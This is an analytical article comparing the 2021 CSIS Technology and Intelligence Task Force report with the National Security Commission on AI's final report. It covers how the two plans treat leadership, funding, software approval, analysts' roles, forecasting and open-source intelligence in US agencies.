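# The CSIS Technology and Intelligence Task Force and the National Security Commission on AI: two 2021 plans for AI in US intelligence

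## The two bodies and what one took from the other

The CSIS Technology and Intelligence Task Force and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) both studied through 2020 how the United States should use artificial intelligence (AI) to protect itself. The task force was a private project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It dealt only with intelligence and published 103 numbered recommendations in January 2021. Congress created the commission, and its final report, published in March 2021, covers national security as a whole, with one of its sixteen chapters on intelligence.

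Both groups addressed the intelligence community, the US government agencies that collect and analyze intelligence. The best known are the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). Many of the agencies, including the NSA, belong to the Defense Department. In 2005 *Leadership and Management*, a chapter from a presidential inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, called the community "a loose confederation of 15 separate intelligence entities". Congress had just created the post of Director of National Intelligence (DNI) to pull the agencies together. The Director has a principal deputy and a staff, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), but each agency still has its own head. Any plan for AI across the community therefore has to work through a Director who coordinates the agencies but doesn't run most of them.

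### The task force

According to *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge* (2021), the CSIS task force's final report, CSIS started the project because its staff saw that scholars had written a good deal about new technology and the future of war but much less, at least in public, about what the same technology meant for intelligence. The task force gave itself twelve months to find out where advanced technology could help produce strategic intelligence, what stood in the way, and what the agencies, Congress, industry and researchers would have to do about it.

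The task force concentrated on AI and machine learning, cloud computing, sensors and data analytics because it judged that agencies could use these soon and that each depends on the others. It only touched on quantum computing, biotechnology and space systems. It also focused on national-level analysis for senior policymakers. It discussed intelligence for troops in the field only where that contributes to national-level analysis, and briefly mentioned covert action and counterintelligence.

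Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Stephanie O'Sullivan, a former principal deputy DNI, led the task force. Haines left at the end of July 2020 and became DNI in January 2021. CSIS's web page *Technology and Intelligence Task Force* lists twelve more members, most of them from the upper ranks of the intelligence agencies. John McLaughlin had been acting director of the CIA, Rick Ledgett deputy director of the NSA, and Robert Cardillo director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which works with satellite imagery and maps. Brian Katz, a CSIS fellow, directed the research and published three briefs during the project: an overview in April 2020, one on collection in July, and one on analysis in October.

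The task force spent three months each on how intelligence is collected, analyzed and distributed to the people who need it. In each block the staff read the existing literature, interviewed people and then presented early findings to a formal meeting of the members, with outside experts and officials present. Over the year they held dozens of interviews with intelligence agencies, the Pentagon, congressional staff, universities and more than a dozen technology firms. The evidence is therefore mostly testimony, and much of it is anonymous, with many endnotes crediting a "senior IC official" or an unnamed firm. The task force ran no trials of its own, and its claims about what AI could do for an analyst are the judgments of experienced people and of companies with products to sell.

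The resulting report has 64 numbered pages. Its top recommendations are for the incoming DNI and agency heads, with requests to Congress and the policymakers who receive intelligence.

### The commission

Section 1051 of the defense act for fiscal year 2019 created the commission. According to NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report, Congress asked for recommendations on advancing AI, machine learning and associated technologies to meet the country's "national security and defense needs", and told the commissioners to consider matters including competitiveness, international cooperation, research investment, the workforce, the risks of military use, ethics and data standards. Congress and the executive branch nominated fifteen commissioners. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was chairman, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman. The commissioners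 also included executives from Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*.

Many government agencies lent NSCAI resources, including civilian and military personnel, according to its *Letter from the Executive Director*.

The commissioners began work in the spring of 2019 and released proposals as they went. They issued an initial report that July, interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, and quarterly recommendations and papers on the pandemic in between. They approved dozens of recommendations at one meeting, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Adopts Recommendations To Strengthen Roles Of DoD, Intelligence CTOs*. As a federal advisory committee, the commission held five public sessions, with about fifteen hours of streamed deliberation. It also answered more than two dozen freedom-of-information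 requests and posted over 700 pages of draft material for comment. The commissioners reached consensus on the final text.

The *Final Report* by Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) has 756 pages and was written for the President and Congress. Besides its sixteen chapters, it contains draft legislation, draft executive orders and "Blueprints for Action" with steps for each department. Unlike a think tank, the commission had a standing invitation to tell Congress how to act, and lawmakers had put some of its earlier proposals into the defense act for fiscal year 2021 before the final report appeared.

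A comparison of the two reports is therefore uneven. The task force's report is entirely about intelligence, while the intelligence chapter in the January draft of the commission's report is five pages long. The commission's plan also has separate chapters on technical staff, the testing of AI systems and civil liberties, which cover intelligence agencies along with the rest of government, so a subject missing from the intelligence chapter may well appear in one of those.

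### What the task force took from the commission

The task force wrote in its acknowledgments that its research had "benefitted from and relied upon" the work of colleagues on the same subject, and it named the commission first. Twelve of the 102 endnotes in the task force's report cite commission documents. Ten of those cite the *Interim Report* of November 2019, several of them for background on authoritarian governments' ability to steer civilian research toward military use, the prospect of AI-driven malware, and data held in systems that cannot exchange it.

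The interim report also supplied the task force with a definition of AI as the ability of a computer system to solve problems and do tasks "that would otherwise require human intelligence". The task force's glossary puts this wording in quotation marks and credits only the interim report. The examples that follow (recognizing patterns, learning from experience, drawing conclusions, making predictions) are outside the quotation marks, and the matching endnote in the main text also credits the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy. The task force added a second definition from a business book, which describes AI as systems that extend human capability by sensing, comprehending, acting and learning. Since the two groups share the first definition, they mean broadly the same thing when they recommend "AI", a wide category that includes image recognition and translation as well as more ambitious uses.

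Two of the 103 recommendations can be traced to the commission's quarterly papers. In R52, the task force proposes a steering committee on emerging technology that the Pentagon and the intelligence community would run jointly, and notes that the commission had also recommended it. The endnote cites a summary of NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020). The word "also" leaves open whether the task force borrowed the idea or reached it independently. The dates make borrowing more likely, since the commission published in March 2020 and the task force's first brief came out in April.

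In R34, the task force more plainly adapted other people's proposals to intelligence. The commission had proposed a US Digital Service Academy, a school to train technologists for government, in its second-quarter recommendations of July 2020. The task force took that proposal as given and asked whether graduates could work at intelligence agencies outside the Defense Department, such as the CIA and ODNI. It asked the same about a "STEM Corps", an idea that its endnote traces to a House bill of April 2020.

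Two recommendations out of 103 is a small share. The task force used the commission mainly for definitions and background, and based the rest of its proposals on its own interviews and older government documents.

### What the commission took from the task force

The task force had little time to influence the commission, which circulated a full draft of its final report in January 2021, the same month the task force reported. Even so, the commission cited the task force twice in that draft.

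Chapter 5 of NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), on pages 54 to 58, has thirteen footnotes. Two of them cite the task force's report, *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge*, published on January 13. It is the only outside work that the chapter's notes cite more than once. The first citation comes at the end of a passage on how AI could help at each stage of intelligence work, from tasking satellites to delivering a finished assessment. For "additional information" on such uses, the note refers readers to pages 8 to 22 of the report, its whole treatment of collection, analysis and distribution. The second citation accompanies a proposal that the DNI appoint an executive to coordinate the collection of intelligence on emerging technology. It refers to a single page, on which the task force discussed raising the standing of technical intelligence.

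The two footnotes suggest that the commission's staff found the task force's report useful as further reading, but that it came too late to influence the draft much. Other notes in the draft give January 7, 9 and 11 as the dates on which the staff last checked various web pages, so a citation of a report published on January 13 must have been among the last additions. Writers also use the phrase "for additional information" to send readers to a fuller treatment of a point they have already made. The commission had already been working on the subject for some time, and NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations*, from October 2020, had a section on applying AI to national security missions.

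That conclusion covers the task force's final report, but the group's ideas were in circulation earlier. Katz's briefs on collection and analysis had been public for months. The commission cited neither in Chapter 5, but people in the same small field can learn of each other's proposals without citing them. Some recommendations in the draft and the task force's report are nearly the same, such as the call for a chief technology officer for the intelligence community, and neither group credits the other for them.

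The March text kept the draft's framework. The sixteen chapters in the online edition of NSCAI's *The Final Report* follow the same order, and the summary of Chapter 5 repeats the draft chapter's opening sentence almost word for word: intelligence will gain more from the rapid adoption of AI than any other national security mission. The March edition's addition on intelligence was a blueprint of detailed steps. The two citations are evidence about the draft and show what the commission's staff had at hand in January.

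### Common sources and a common member

Some of the agreement between the groups goes back to *The AIM Initiative*, a strategy for "augmenting intelligence using machines" that ODNI published in January 2019, before either report came out, with a foreword by Sue Gordon, then the principal deputy DNI. The task force credited the initiative with laying the groundwork for its own study. It cited the strategy in thirteen endnotes and the commission in twelve. It drew on the strategy for topics including the definition of computer vision, the danger that an adversary could corrupt an AI system's training data, and the work of labeling data by hand. The task force's proposal for a new approach to recruiting and managing talent (R28) explicitly builds on the initiative.

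The commission used it too. In the draft of Chapter 5, the commissioners wrote that the initiative had provided "direction and a framework for broader adoption" of AI, and they wanted the proposed chief technology officer to oversee it. Both groups started from the agencies' own strategy and asked why the agencies had not gone further with it. Their later agreement on a diagnosis is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently, because both may have taken it from ODNI.

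In 2020, the House intelligence committee's Subcommittee on Strategic Technologies and Advanced Research had produced *Rightly Scaled, Carefully Open, Infinitely Agile*, an eighteen-month study based on a review of existing work and interviews with intelligence leaders and experts. The subcommittee praised the intelligence community's money, people and technology, but found that secrecy, compartmentalization, rules and "a culture that often punishes risk" held innovation back. The task force similarly named culture, ahead of technology, as the primary obstacle, and described agencies that shy away from new tools and outside information. It cited the House report in its acknowledgments, where it thanked the staff of both congressional intelligence committees. The commission did not cite the House report in its draft Chapter 5, but made a related complaint there that agencies consider the risk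 of adopting a technology and overlook the disadvantages of doing without it.

One person, Jason Matheny, belonged to both groups. He was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had earlier run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds long-range research for the agencies. CSIS lists him as a member of the task force, and he is also named in the commission's October 2020 report and in the member list of NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary*. Neither group recorded which ideas, if any, he carried from one to the other. He was one of fourteen original members of the task force and one of fifteen members of the commission, so it would be a stretch to attribute the overlap between the reports to him.

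The citations do show close ties between the two groups. In proposing a national center to test AI systems against hostile attack (R97), the task force cited a paper by Haines and two colleagues at WestExec Advisors, a consulting firm. The citation links to the website of Matheny's center. The commission's draft, in a passage on hackers' use of AI, cites a study of automated cyberattacks by the same center.

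### Sponsors and executives

Booz Allen Hamilton, Rebellion Defense, Redhorse and TRSS (Thomson Reuters Special Services) paid for the task force. All four sell consulting, software or data to government. This invites a conflict-of-interest objection, since the task force recommended that agencies buy commercial AI quickly (R9), loosen their purchasing habits and talk to vendors more often. Firms of the same kind also provided much of the evidence. Anduril, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Palantir and Primer AI were among those that briefed the group, and about two dozen endnotes cite interviews with companies. For example, the task force argued that procurement is too slow using figures from two software firms. One reported ten months between contract award and the start of work, and the other reported two and a half years from the statement of requirements to the first delivery.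 Those delays may be typical, but the task force gave no agency's figures for comparison.

In its defense, CSIS named the sponsors in the report and on the project's page, but not the amounts they gave. It also states that it takes no policy positions as an institution and that the views in its publications are those of the authors. Disclosure lets readers take the sponsors' interests into account, but it cannot show whether the sponsors influenced the report. The House subcommittee, a public body, had also found a culture hostile to risk, which is a better answer to the objection. That finding supports the task force's diagnosis more than its remedy, because an agency more willing to take risks could just as well build its own software or hire its own engineers.

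Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all stood to gain if the government bought more cloud computing and AI, and their executives sat on the commission and voted on whether to recommend it. The draft of Chapter 5, for example, cites the intelligence community's 2013 contract for a commercial cloud service as a sign that the community had moved early. The supplier was Amazon, whose executive Andrew Jassy was a commissioner. The commission's safeguards were open sessions, posted drafts, released records and the need for all fifteen members to agree. Congress had asked for advice on a technology that these companies were building, and a panel without them would have known less about it. But consensus among fifteen people is a weak check when several of them share the same interest.

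## Who should lead, pay for and approve new technology

### What held the agencies back

The CSIS task force blamed culture more than technology because it found no shortage of useful tools or of companies willing to supply them. It thought the agencies reward people for not failing. Officials deciding whether to buy a new tool consider what could go wrong, such as a cyberattack, but not what the agency loses by going without it. The task force wanted them to weigh both. Its model was the CIA's Directorate of Operations, which recruits and runs spies and routinely balances security against bold action. But elsewhere in its report, the task force described the same kind of officers as attached to traditional methods and slow to take up digital skills, so their willingness to take risks in the field evidently doesn't extend to software.

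Agency leaders often stay in a job for only two or three years, but investments in AI need longer. A leader who starts one has to fund it and answer for any early failure, while a successor may get the benefit. Two software firms reported long procurement delays to the task force. One delay lasted ten months and came after the agency had chosen its supplier, so comparing bids can't explain it. Another was a wait of two and a half years for a first delivery, about as long as many leaders stay in the job.

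According to the task force, agencies already have flexible purchasing powers but don't use them enough. This is its best evidence for blaming slow adoption on culture, since new legal powers would do little for officials who don't use the ones they have. But the task force also reported that analysts may face too many tools, some poorly suited to their work, and that small gains may not justify the time it takes to learn them. Analysts who reject a poor tool for that reason are making a sensible choice. The task force couldn't tell from its interviews how much of the slow adoption came from fear of failure and how much from weak products.

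In the January draft of Chapter 5, NSCAI instead emphasized "critical barriers in authorities, policies, budgets, data sharing, and technical standards", a list that does not include culture. The commissioners added that none of the chapter's recommendations would work without substantial reform of security clearances. In the draft of Chapter 6, on technical staff, they called the shortage of talent in the Pentagon and the intelligence community the "greatest impediment" to being AI-ready by 2025. By then, they wanted staff to have the basic digital skills, computing and software to use AI throughout their work. In the March edition's summary of Chapter 6, NSCAI still warned that without digital experts the government would remain unprepared to buy, build or use AI.

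The commission treated culture as a problem for the whole government. In the draft's introduction it asked for changes in "organizational cultures, and mindsets" across national security, and in its March executive summary it called for "a significant change in mindset". In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that Americans had not yet grappled with how profoundly AI would affect them.

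The two groups saw many of the same obstacles, including slow purchasing and data that agencies can't share. The task force traced many of them to culture, while the commission's intelligence chapter treated them as problems in their own right. If the commission was right, a capable official with enough power and money could clear most of the obstacles, but if culture is the cause, the agencies might find reasons to work around that official too.

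### Four shared proposals

Despite the different diagnoses, four of the remedies are much the same. In the table, "draft" marks details from the commission's January draft.

| Proposal | Who would be in charge | Money | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief technology officer | Both: the director of science and technology at ODNI | No sum from either | Task force: none. Commission (draft): part of being AI-ready by 2025 |
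| Technology fund | Task force: ODNI and the chief technology officer. Commission: ODNI | Task force: no sum. Commission: $1 billion, either in total or each year | Task force: none. Commission: fiscal years 2022 to 2032 |
| Joint steering committee | Both: the principal deputy DNI, the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | No sum from either | None from either |
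| Faster software approval | Task force: mainly the principal deputy DNI. Commission (draft): a new council at ODNI | No sum from either | Task force: none. Commission (draft): part of being AI-ready by 2025 |

**The chief technology officer.** In R79 the task force asked the DNI only to "consider" strengthening ODNI's science and technology office and making its director the chief technology officer for the whole community. It did not list the officer's powers. Yet several of its other recommendations depend on this appointment. The officer would help run the technology fund (R80) and work with In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in startups on the agencies' behalf, to draw up a common approach to venture capital firms (R59). The officer would also oversee a possible new innovation and procurement center (R54).

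The commission was firmer than the task force. According to Defense Daily, it had already approved a chief technology officer for the intelligence community in a draft interim report, along with a stronger role for the Pentagon's technology chief. In the January draft of its final report, the commission wrote that the DNI "should designate" as chief technology officer the same ODNI director the task force had in mind. The officer would set and enforce common technical standards, lead purchasing reform, and supervise research, prototypes and the testing of systems under development.

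The power to enforce standards could make the most difference, because the agencies' systems are often incompatible. But the draft doesn't explain what the officer could do if an agency refused to comply. The task force's officer would at least have money to offer agencies that cooperated. An officer who could both enforce standards, as the commission proposed, and help run a fund, as the task force proposed, would be stronger than either version.

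A promotion would also leave other officials with overlapping duties. The National Academies' *Improving the Intelligence Community's Leveraging of the Full Science and Technology Ecosystem* (2022) describes responsibilities split between the director of science and technology, a national intelligence officer and a national intelligence manager. The split creates "unhelpful compartmentalization", according to the study, even though the other two officials' knowledge of foreign technology is important in shaping the US program. Neither the task force nor the commission explained how the new chief technology officer would work with those two officials.

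The task force wanted a "Technology Investment Fund" that could spend money over several years on capabilities that only intelligence agencies need, mainly in biotechnology, quantum technology, fast mobile networks, space systems and versions of AI built for secret work. The fund would use prizes and "Other Transactions", which are agreements outside the ordinary procurement rules. The task force described the fund as "significant" but gave no figure. In a separate recommendation (R84), it asked Congress to stop agencies from using basic research budgets to cover operating shortfalls.

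NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table*, an appendix to the March report, gives two conflicting amounts in its only line for Chapter 5. The description column lists a "10-year, $1 billion, Program of Record", meaning a program with its own place in the long-term budget, to pay for technologies listed in a technology annex to the National Intelligence Strategy. That works out at $100 million a year. But the amounts column lists $1 billion annually for fiscal years 2022 to 2032, or $11 billion over eleven years. A note under the table calls all the figures "initial estimates" but doesn't settle which amount the commission meant.

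The fund's size would decide how much it could do. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Senate Report 119-51* puts the fiscal year 2026 request for the National Intelligence Program, the budget for national-level intelligence, at $81.9 billion. A fund of $100 million would be about 0.1 percent of that, enough for some promising projects but hardly for quantum computing and satellites as well. At $1 billion a year, it would be just over 1 percent, enough to give agencies a reason to compete for it.

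The January draft of Chapter 5 doesn't mention a fund. The commission may have added one after the task force proposed it, or may have planned all along to put it in the more detailed blueprint.

Both groups proposed a joint steering committee with the same three chairs. The task force grouped the committee (R52) with proposals for coordinating purchases and did not list its duties. It only suggested, in R53, that the Pentagon and the intelligence community also hold yearly conferences on AI and acquisition.

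In March 2020, the commission said the committee would assess new threats, guide defense investment and have the authority to push for the adoption of technology that might otherwise lack priority. The commissioners thought only top leaders could overcome barriers between organizations. But they presented the idea as part of a section on AI in the Defense Department, and two of the three chairs would come from the Pentagon. That makes sense for the Pentagon's own agencies, such as the NSA, but only the third chair, the principal deputy DNI, would speak for the CIA.

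An agency's security officials have to approve a program before it runs on a classified network. When each agency does its own review, a program already in use at one agency may wait months for approval at the next. Both groups wanted to end this repetition, in somewhat different ways.

The task force proposed a cloud computing system for the whole intelligence community, where a single approval would cover a program's use in every agency (R89). It also recommended that the principal deputy DNI draw up a framework for weighing the chance of failure against the consequences of doing nothing (R47) and lead a review of purchasing rules (R48). It encouraged agencies to give users early versions of software and improve them from feedback (R56).

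In its January draft, NSCAI proposed "reciprocal accreditation", under which agencies would accept each other's approvals by default, and automating regular upgrades as far as possible. A new Senior Risk Management Council at ODNI would weigh the risks of adopting new technology against the risks of going without it. The commission found the government's standard framework for managing security risk useful overall, but wrote in a footnote that it can cause delays or keep agencies from using the latest commercial AI.

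Reciprocal approval could start sooner because agencies wouldn't have to move their work to a common cloud, but they would have to trust each other's reviews. If a program approved by one agency leaks another agency's secrets, the second agency suffers for a decision it didn't make, so its security chief has a good reason to repeat the review, whatever the general policy. A single approval for a shared cloud removes that choice, but one missed flaw could then expose every agency using it. Neither group named an official who could overrule an agency that insisted on its own review. In 2026, ExecutiveGov described ODNI as still pushing toward a shared repository of security authorizations.

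### A deputy and a board

Only the task force wanted to put the principal deputy DNI in charge of innovation (R45). The deputy would make innovation the job's top priority and run an "Intelligence Innovation Initiative" (R44) that would include many of the report's other proposals. The DNI would decide what the portfolio covered.

The commission's draft gives much of this work to the chief technology officer instead. The principal deputy is the second-ranking official at ODNI, and so can deal with agency heads on more equal terms and settle disputes that a technical director can't. But a chief technology officer is more likely to understand the systems and has fewer other duties. The task force's deputy would have to chair the steering committee, write the risk framework, review purchasing and persuade agencies to open up their data, on top of helping to run ODNI. Even with innovation as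 the official priority, a foreign crisis could easily take up the deputy's time.

The task force also proposed an Intelligence Innovation Board (R58), which would bring together people from technology companies, research, venture capital and the agencies. It would meet every quarter, with smaller groups meeting more often. Its main purpose was to tell agencies about new technology and how they might use it. In later recommendations the task force gave the board much more to do, such as helping to place intelligence officers at technology companies for a year (R63) and leading a fellowship for science graduates (R70). Agencies and companies from the other Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) would also join (R74).

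Regular contact of this kind could help reduce the mismatch between tools and users, since software designers would hear earlier what analysts need. It would also let companies promote their products to the people who buy them. The task force's description of the board includes no rule for members who sell to the agencies.

### Draft laws and advice to a director

The commission wrote for people who make laws and budgets. Its March 2020 paper included legislative language and a funding table, and the commissioners timed it for when Congress was considering the fiscal year 2021 budget. They said that waiting a year for the final report would not serve the national interest. The final report has a table that matches each funding request with a department, and draft legislation that a congressional aide could copy into a bill with few changes.

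The table also makes mistakes easier to find. Anyone drafting a bill for the intelligence fund would have to choose between $1 billion in total and $1 billion a year, and could ask the commission which it meant. The task force describes its fund only as "significant", so there is no figure to check and Congress would have to work out the amount itself.

The task force, by contrast, asked the new DNI and the heads of the agencies to "commit early" to its leading recommendations. This suits many of its ideas, because a DNI can give a deputy new duties, order a review or set up an advisory forum without waiting for a new program in the budget. The new DNI, Haines, was also unusually receptive, since she had co-chaired the task force. But the next director can easily drop these initiatives, and the task force itself had warned that leaders change often. A law takes longer to pass but is harder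 to abandon. The technology fund needed Congress in any case, as the task force acknowledged when it asked for "congressional support".

### Whether new offices can change a culture

The task force accepted that culture would change slowly and relied mainly on leaders to change it. It argued that staff are less likely to try a new technology when their superiors haven't openly supported it. A senior official for innovation would show that support, provided that budgets and personnel decisions backed it up. Early users could then persuade colleagues by showing them results, and policymakers could ask for intelligence products that used AI. The task force was also encouraged by how quickly agencies had adapted during the pandemic, breaking down old barriers to keep working, and it asked ODNI to study what they had learned about remote work (R87). The episode suggests that some barriers were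 less fixed than they had seemed, though it doesn't show that agencies will remove them without an emergency.

In its detailed recommendations, the task force said less about the incentives it had blamed. The sixteen recommendations on the workforce and organizational culture (R28 to R43) are nearly all about hiring, training, pay and careers. R40, one of the few that offer a direct reward for new ideas, supports a CIA program that lets officers take credit for inventions through patents. In R48 the task force asked for a review that would "incentivize greater risk-taking", but it didn't explain how an agency should treat an officer whose project fails, which is what officers would most need to know if fear of failure is the main obstacle.

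New offices and funds fit the commission's diagnosis better, since it thought the barriers lay largely in rules, budgets and standards. In its March executive summary, NSCAI called for leadership from the White House, the Cabinet and Congress, and dismissed simply "adding a few new positions in the Pentagon for Silicon Valley technologists" as a solution. For intelligence, the January draft also makes a more practical suggestion, that agencies measure what they gain from new technology, assess the risk of going without it, and use the results to ask Congress for more flexible funding. Such figures could also help inside the agencies by giving cautious managers evidence to weigh against the dangers that security officers list.

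Later observers disagreed about how much new offices achieve. The Cipher Brief's *How Does the Intelligence Community Adapt in the Age of AI* quotes the task force on the culture of caution and cites the CIA's new technology mission center and first chief technology officer as signs of change. These steps show what the CIA's director wanted, but not whether analysts had begun to work differently. SCSP, a project Schmidt led after the commission, found that leaders understood the problem and had tried to deal with it, but had not yet produced lasting change across the intelligence community.

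*A Roadmap to Rebuild America's Intelligence Community*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, makes the most direct criticism. It describes the CIA's Directorate of Digital Innovation as expensive and distracting, and argues that such organizations exist only because mission leaders haven't been held accountable for adopting new technology. On this view, a new innovation office can make the problem worse by letting everyone else leave technology to specialists. The task force similarly reported that many technical staff had no part in the daily work of core missions.

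The criticism is strongest against the innovation board and the separate procurement center, which would do work that mission leaders could do themselves. It is weaker against common standards and shared software approval, because the head of a CIA mission center can't make the NSA accept the CIA's security review. That requires someone with authority over both agencies.

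## What AI should do in intelligence work

A chief technology officer or a technology fund can bring AI into an agency, but managers still have to decide which work to give it. The task force and the commission both expected machines to take on a lot of routine work, but they disagreed about whether the analyst's role should always be reserved for people.

### Analysts and the 2030 goal

The CSIS task force argued that AI can already help analysts with "what" questions, because software can gather and connect far more data about a country than any person can read. It considered AI weaker on "why" questions, which concern the motives of foreign leaders and the history and personalities behind their decisions. The task force concluded that AI "neither can nor should" automate or replace the analyst.

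The "can" rested on the weaknesses of AI in 2020. It was brittle, failing in strange ways when conditions changed slightly. It also often couldn't show its reasoning and was poor at working out causes. All of these could improve. For the "should", the task force pointed to analysts' judgment and knowledge of context. This is also a claim about ability, and it would weaken if machines caught up. In discussing briefings, the task force argued that policymakers must hear what they need to know and not just what they want to know. That is a better reason, because an agency needs someone who is accountable for telling them.

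The commission looked further ahead, recommending, according to VentureBeat, that the intelligence community "seek to fully automate many tasks by 2030". This is a reporter's summary, and it doesn't specify the tasks or the conditions. The date is five years after the commission's target for being AI-ready. *Upholding Democratic Values*, the chapter on civil liberties in NSCAI's final report, treats the proper roles of human and machine analysis as an unsettled question, including for predictions.

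For most tasks, then, the two plans differ in how far ahead they look. The task force itself would let machines take over analysis that they do "as ably or better", including first drafts of some reports. It wanted people to stay "in the loop" of AI applications until users had validated the model, which implies that people might later step back. The real disagreement is over replacing analysts altogether, which the task force ruled out and the commission seems to have left open.

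SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) reported that managers of intelligence analysts had banned generative AI or limited it to narrow uses such as summarizing documents, partly because they doubted that it added much to a well-trained expert's work. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* describes a more recent view from the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, who predicted that AI would become an everyday "co-worker" that helps analysts draft reports and test conclusions. His prediction is still close to the task force's plan, in which an analyst stays in charge.

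### A possible troop movement

Suppose a policymaker asks whether a country is moving troops toward a neighbor's border. Thousands of satellite images, foreign news reports and social media posts are arriving, and the reports and posts are in several languages.

**Tasking the sensors.** Agencies traditionally respond to a question like this by pointing satellites, intercepting communications and asking human sources. The CSIS task force wanted them to search their own files and public sources first, since a commercial satellite image or a resident's video might answer part of the question. Software would then schedule sensors to fill the gaps, eventually with "limited need for human involvement". If a sensor picked up an unusual radio signal, the software could automatically direct a satellite to look at its source. NSCAI's January draft also described AI helping to task satellites. SCSP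 later imagined generative AI continuously revising requests to collectors as analysts learned more and policymakers asked new questions.

**Sorting.** The task force would automate some of the sorting inside the sensor (R8). Software there would examine the images and send back only those that seemed important, saving time and bandwidth. But if the software missed a convoy, no analyst would see it. As NSCAI acknowledged, an agency that deploys any AI system has to accept some false alarms and misses. An agency could keep a sample of the discarded images for people to check, though sending them would use some of the bandwidth saved.

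The task force would rely heavily on machines for translation and summary. Image recognition would pick out and label vehicles, and language software would transcribe, translate and summarize intercepted calls and identify the voices. In R9 the task force urged agencies to move quickly to buy commercial products for sorting and summarizing reports, while watching for security risks and poor performance. These tasks are also the most likely candidates for the commission's 2030 goal. The commission wrote that AI could help analysts "sift through and triage masses of information" to find patterns and threats.

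The analyst now has a map of the movements and perhaps a machine-written draft. Some of the videos may be fake, and the task force thought people would find the next generation of fakes nearly impossible to detect without AI. If the troops are real, they may be there for an exercise, a bluff or an attack. The task force left that judgment to the analyst, who can draw on secret reports about the other government's plans. But it also wanted software to look for evidence against the analyst's view, and suggested that leaders could require analysts to respond to the software's objections before publication. This is a good use for software that an agency doesn't yet trust to reach the conclusion, because an analyst needs only a little time to deal with a weak objection.

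To help brief policymakers, software could condense existing reports into a draft answer, fit it to the policymaker's schedule and prepare a less classified version for others. In R23, the task force also asked ODNI to test whether AI could instantly decide who needs to see a report, based on factors such as the reader's rank and location. In R77, it proposed using AI to remove sensitive details so that allies could receive intelligence sooner. The commission's draft would likewise have AI help deliver finished assessments.

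The task force still wanted the analyst to choose what the policymaker sees. It worried that a recommendation algorithm would learn to supply reports that confirm what its reader already thinks. There may also be too few customers to provide enough data to train such an algorithm well. A former senior ODNI official told the task force that the number "is not 1 but is still very small". Yet the task force proposed sending automated alerts to decisionmakers as well as analysts. In the troop example, an official could receive an alarming video before anyone had checked whether it was three years old.

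### Scoring the forecasts

The CSIS task force wanted more use of the intelligence community's prediction market to improve forecasts, such as whether troops will cross a border. In this market, officers from different agencies forecast future events and the system combines their estimates. The task force reported that the market had been more accurate than traditional analysis in head-to-head comparisons, but gave no figures or source. It attributed this accuracy to a large and varied group knowing more than any one office, and to individual errors tending to cancel out.

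In R13, the task force asked the National Intelligence Council (NIC), which produces assessments for the whole intelligence community, to send the White House's National Security Council a quarterly update from the prediction market. The NIC would also include a market forecast with most of its key judgments, so that policymakers could immediately see when the two differed.

R14 would have agencies hold forecasting tournaments between people, AI models and combinations of the two. One team would use only open sources, to show how much accuracy the secret information adds. The task force wanted the accuracy of analysis to become "an empirical matter rather than just a speculative one". Similar tournaments could test its claim that AI lags on "why". If a model repeatedly beat analysts at predicting what foreign leaders would do, the claim would be hard to maintain. But a tournament can only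 score questions with clear outcomes, and invasions are rare. It also can't show what would persuade the other side to turn back, which may matter more to a president than the odds of an invasion.

### Who should handle open sources

Much of the early evidence in the troop example is public. The CSIS task force wanted agencies to treat open-source intelligence as a foundation of their work, equal to intercepted messages or reports from spies. At the time, the intelligence community's Open Source Center was part of a CIA directorate, and no task force member thought it belonged there. They wanted a body that could serve every agency, publish unclassified analysis for diplomats and the public, work with foreign partners and employ people waiting for security clearances, and they considered three options.

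| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| An independent agency, which would be the community's 18th | Stays close to daily intelligence work and could perform most or all of the functions the task force wanted | Requires building an agency almost from scratch, and might still struggle in a culture that prefers secrets |
| A move to the State Department | Easier contact with companies and researchers. Diplomats already rely on unclassified information, and the center could support public diplomacy | Distance from daily intelligence work could keep open sources on the margins, and the other agencies would miss the benefits |
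| A center under ODNI | Could serve all agencies without pressure from any one of them, alongside ODNI's existing work on innovation and outreach | ODNI is supposed to coordinate, not run a major collection and analysis center |

The objection to the State Department seems the most serious, because the task force's purpose was to bring open sources into everyday analysis. The objection to ODNI is weaker than it looks, because ODNI already housed the National Counterterrorism Center, which the task force named as a model. An independent agency would have more standing than a center, but it would take longer to set up.

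The task force members couldn't agree, so they asked ODNI and Congress to commission a study (R25). They had wanted to avoid proposing any reorganization of the agencies, and took up the question only after concluding that the existing center couldn't do what they wanted. Several of their other proposals didn't depend on the answer. ODNI could appoint someone to lead open-source work in the meantime (R26), and the center could open unclassified offices near technology companies, starting in the San Francisco Bay Area (R27). A small team at the CIA would try using AI and open sources on a hard problem such as foreign disinformation (R10). The task force thought a visible success would win people over faster than any paper or speech.

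The commission seems to have planned to work through the existing agencies, since its funding table includes nothing for a new open-source agency. *Intelligence Innovation* (2024), from Schmidt's later project, SCSP, did call for a dedicated open-source body.

### Intelligence on foreign technology

Science and technology intelligence covers other countries' research, technology and plans for using it. An analyst watching a foreign army might need it to judge whether the army's new drones work. According to the CSIS task force, agencies had focused less on this subject than on foreign leaders, armed forces, politics and economies.

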